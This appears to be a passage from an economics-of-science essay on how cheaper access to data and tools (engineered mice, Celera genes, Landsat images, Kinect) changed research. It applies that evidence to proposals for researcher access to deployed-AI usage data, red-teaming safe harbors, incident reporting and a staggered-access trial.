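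*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 of these mice with 2,041 others that the agreements did not affect. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper describing it. After the agreements, yearly citations to the papers on the affected mice rose by 30% relative to the others. Citations from senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse's paper before rose by 38%. Citations from those who had rose by only 13%, which could be due to chance.

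The new papers also covered new subjects. The number of keywords that had never appeared with a mouse before rose by 26%, while the number of familiar keywords did not rise, as it would have if scientists had only written more papers of the old kind. But "new" means new to a particular mouse, so many of the newcomers may have been experienced mouse geneticists. These estimates come from a draft. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) reached the same conclusions and found that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements.

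The second case concerns 1,682 human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera held rights over them from 2001 to 2003. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research but could not pass it on, and anyone who wanted to sell a resulting product had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions were mild and short, since everyone knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

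Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, found that Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after Celera lost its rights, and compared genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Together, the tests suggest that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. The 2002 and 2003 genes soon attracted similar numbers of papers a year, but knowledge about the 2003 genes never caught up, which is consistent with a permanent loss of about one year's research. Williams measured the amount of research, not who did it or whether they tried new subjects.

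Landsat, NASA's series of Earth-observing satellites, went through a similar change. From 1985 to 1995 a private operator charged $4,400 for each image and banned buyers from sharing them. The US government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed scientists to share. A typical study needs about six images, so the images for one fell in cost from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

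Each Landsat image covers a fixed block of land about 115 miles across. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) compared blocks that had many clear images by 1985 with blocks that had few, often because of cloud. Cheaper images should matter more where there are more of them. After 1995, the number of papers a year on the well-covered blocks roughly tripled relative to the others, though the average block had only 0.15 papers a year.

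Many of the new papers came from teams in which nobody had used Landsat during the private period. These newcomers were the first to study 3,982 places, compared with 1,965 for teams with an experienced member. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to cover a new place. They also brought in new topics, such as the freshwater snails that spread a parasitic disease in China's Sichuan province. This part of the evidence is descriptive, and some newcomers were presumably young scientists who would have started using satellite images whatever the images cost.

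The fourth case is the closest to machine learning. In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a $150 motion sensor for its Xbox games console. Within days a Spanish student released free software that let other devices read the sensor's output. Before Kinect, researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions needed cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000 and a lot of custom programming.

*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) matched researchers in computing and electrical engineering with others who had similar records before 2011. Those who already worked on motion sensing published 9% more papers than their matches over the next four years. Those who took up motion sensing after the launch published 65% more. The newcomers also went from an average of 2.8 topics a year to 3.9, while their matches stayed at 2.7.

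The 65% is probably too high. A researcher who publishes a lot for some other reason is more likely to have at least one paper on motion sensing, and so to count as a newcomer. The newcomers also published 36% more papers on other subjects. Furman and Teodoridis see this as a wider benefit of the sensor, but it could also mean that these researchers' output was already rising. The 9% doesn't have this problem, because it covers people who had chosen motion sensing before Kinect existed.

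| Change in access | Comparison | Effect on output | New people | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered mice (Murray and colleagues) | Mice outside the agreements | 30% more citations | Yes | Yes |
| Gene sequences (Williams) | Genes never held by Celera, and the same genes over time | 20–30% less research under restrictions | Not measured | Not measured |
| Satellite images (Nagaraj and colleagues) | Places with few clear images | Papers tripled | Yes, but descriptive | Yes, but descriptive |
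| Motion sensor (Furman and Teodoridis) | Researchers with similar records | 9% more papers for specialists, 65% for newcomers | Yes, but they selected themselves | Yes, mostly among newcomers |

Machine learning research has also become cheaper, but the evidence on this is weaker. *The miracle of the commons and the democratization of science*, an Elsevier essay, reports that NeurIPS papers came from about 200 institutions in 2013 and about 1,300 in 2020. It attributes the increase to free code, rented computing power and good public datasets. But the field also became much more popular and better paid in those years, so many of the new institutions might have published there anyway.

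### Why broad data can widen a search

These results seem to conflict with the streetlight effect, in which having data on one decent project keeps researchers from looking for a better one. The difference is probably how much of the field the data cover. A Landsat image of one place helps researchers study that place, but the whole collection covered most of the world, including places that few people had studied.

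Genetics provides a clearer example. Scientists looking for the cause of a disease used to pick a gene they suspected and test it, which kept them near genes they already knew. A *genome-wide association study* instead compares the DNA of people with and without the disease across the whole genome, so a gene that nobody suspected can turn up. *Data-Driven Search and Innovation* (Tranchero, 2021) compared the gene-disease links that each method found from 1980 to 2016. Links from genome-wide studies were 154% more likely to involve little-studied genes. They also had more scientific impact on average, though targeted studies did better for genes that scientists already understood well. Scientists chose which method to use, so the comparison can't prove that the method caused the difference.

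A tool built on partial data can have the opposite effect. In *Prediction technologies and innovation*, Clancy describes Kim's research on Phaser, a program that helps scientists work out protein structures. After Phaser was introduced, the number of solved structures grew 7% more in groups of proteins that already had a known structure than in groups without one. Some of the extra work seems to have gone into less important proteins.

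In the earlier example of the streetlight effect, an unknown project is worth 3.5 on average (10 with probability 0.2, 5 with probability 0.3), so a researcher with time for only one project will choose a known one worth 5. Now suppose there is a rough test for every unknown project, which flags all the top ones and wrongly flags a fifth of the rest. The chance that a flagged project is a top one is

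0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 56%

and a flagged project is worth about 6.4 on average. The researcher will now leave the known project, even without caring about anyone else's results. If the test wrongly flagged more than 40% of the rest, a flagged project would be worth less than 5 and the researcher would stay put.

False alarms are a serious problem. *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) examines how drug companies respond to genome-wide studies. The average study reported 14 new links between genes and diseases, of which 12 were probably false. Patent applications involving a gene and a disease more than doubled after a study linked the two, but over a third of them involved false links. Companies that had already done research on the gene pursued fewer links and chose better ones.

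For AI, this supports taking small samples from many products. Researchers who can get 100,000 conversations could take them all from one popular chatbot, or take 2,000 from each of 50 assistants in banks, shops, hospitals and public offices. Sampling 50 assistants is more likely to reveal a common problem in a product that nobody has examined, but it is much worse for finding rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times in 100,000 conversations from one chatbot, but a sample of 2,000 would have only an 18% chance of containing it. The drug companies' mistakes also suggest that people who know banking or medicine should check any apparent failures before others build on them.

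### Badges and conference rules

Recognition costs less than data, and its best-known success is the open-data badge. In January 2014, the journal *Psychological Science* began putting this small image on papers whose authors made their data public. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell et al., 2016) found that under 3% of the journal's papers reported open data before the badges and 39% did in the first half of 2015. Rates at similar journals without badges stayed low.

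The comparison rules out a general rise in data sharing across psychology as the explanation, but not other changes at the journal. The journal changed other rules at the same time, including asking authors to disclose more about their methods. Authors who already liked to share data may also have begun sending it more of their papers.

*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a much less encouraging result from a randomised trial. The trial offered a badge for sharing data to researchers on 80 medical papers and not to those on another 80. Two papers in each group shared their data. With numbers this small, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, and patients' records are harder to share than the results of psychology experiments. But a badge alone is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 39%.

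Badges also reward people for sharing data they already have, rather than for studying something new. Academics could earn few badges for data on deployed AI, because companies hold most of that data.

In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work, and the next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed what authors wrote. Such an analysis can show which harms authors thought of, but not whether the requirement led any author to choose a different project. It seems unlikely to have changed topics in the first year, since most authors probably wrote the statement after finishing the research.

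NeurIPS added a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, which gave researchers a new way to earn credit for building them. The share of papers presenting benchmarks has risen since then, but chatbots also created a need for new tests. A fair evaluation of the track's effect would compare the share of such papers at NeurIPS and at conferences without such a track, before and after 2021. It would also have to count papers in workshops and journals, because the track may have drawn some papers that would otherwise have been published elsewhere.

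### Proposals for access to deployed AI

Four proposals could make deployment-time research easier or more rewarding: access to usage data, legal protection for outside testers, requirements to report incidents, and places to publish field studies.

**Usage data.** The evidence from other fields most directly supports sharing this data with researchers, especially if anyone qualified can get access. Most of the gain from the mouse agreements came from scientists who had not worked with a given mouse before, and a scheme that invites a few well-known groups would miss people like them. Celera's restrictions did lasting harm although they ended within two years. Delayed access to usage data could do more harm, because AI products change while researchers wait and genes do not.

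But sharing mice or satellite images doesn't compromise anyone's privacy. Landsat scientists could pass images to one another freely, which may have mattered more than the lower price. Researchers can't do that with private conversations, so supervised access will probably have a smaller effect. OpenAI's duty in Europe to share data with approved researchers has not yet taken effect.

**Protection for outside testing.** Someone who tries to get past a live chatbot's filters may break the company's terms of use and lose their account, or may fear a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do this in good faith and follow agreed rules.

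Scientists could already get Onco mice from a non-profit supplier before the agreements, but DuPont's licences restricted what they could do with the results. Removing those legal terms raised citations by 27%. The increase was 47% for Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to obtain as well as legally restricted. Legal terms can evidently discourage research even when the material is available. A promise not to sue would similarly help people test a filter from outside, but it wouldn't give them the logs they need to study monitoring, and it might mainly produce more red-teaming.

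Changing US copyright law would probably help less. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption for research on generative AI, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control over accounts. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

A legal duty to report incidents could produce the kind of broad data that widens a search, because it covers every company of a given type, including those that would never report voluntarily. The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has placed a reporting duty on large developers since January 2026. Neither duty would cover wrong refund advice from a retailer's chatbot.

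Researchers will see only what the authorities publish. SB 53 provides for an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, starting in 2027. Researchers could use it to learn which kinds of failure deserve attention, but to find out why a safeguard failed, they would need individual reports with the sensitive details removed.

**Venues for field studies.** A conference could open a track for studies of systems in use, with its own reviewing criteria. Of the four proposals, this would cost the least but has the least evidence behind it. It would help researchers who already have data but can't get their work published, though it would do little for those without data. To find out whether the track produced new research, organisers could ask authors whether they would have done the study without it and, if so, where they would have submitted the paper.

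### A trial of staggered access

Staggered access would improve on the lottery described earlier, because every applicant eventually gets the data, which makes it easier to recruit a comparison group. Suppose a group of companies opens records from 50 deployed assistants through a secure site. The records include what the filters blocked and what the monitors flagged, as well as the conversations. If 300 research teams apply, the organisers could assign them at random to three equal groups:

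1. 100 teams get 100,000 conversations from a single assistant.
2. 100 teams get 2,000 conversations from each of the 50 assistants.
3. 100 teams wait two years and then choose either set.

At least half the teams should consist of people who have published on training or red-teaming but never on a system in use. The organisers should randomise these teams separately, so that each group gets the same number. Teams from the same laboratory should go into the same group, because they are likely to share what they find.

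The main outcome would be the share of teams that publicly post at least one study with evidence from a deployed system within two years. Evidence from any source should count, because teams still waiting for access could not otherwise qualify. Two people who don't know which group each team is in should read the papers and decide which ones qualify. The analysis should include teams that received access and never used it, since their lack of interest affects how much giving teams access changes research.

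If 10% of the waiting teams and 25% of the teams given access posted such a study, the trial would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If access raised the share only to 15%, the chance would be about 20%, so a null result would not rule out a small effect.

The organisers should also count each team's papers on other topics. If teams with access publish more deployment studies and correspondingly fewer training papers, access has shifted research. If their other work stays the same, access has added to it, perhaps because the teams hired more people. The organisers could also count the products and types of failure that no earlier paper had covered, to see whether the second group searched more widely than the first, as the genetics results suggest it would.

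The waiting teams could bias the result if they expect good data in two years and put off deployment studies they would otherwise have done now. This would make access look more effective than it is. The organisers could check for this by following similar researchers who never applied. If the waiting teams' deployment work fell after the draw while these researchers' work did not, part of the apparent benefit would come from the waiting teams postponing their studies.
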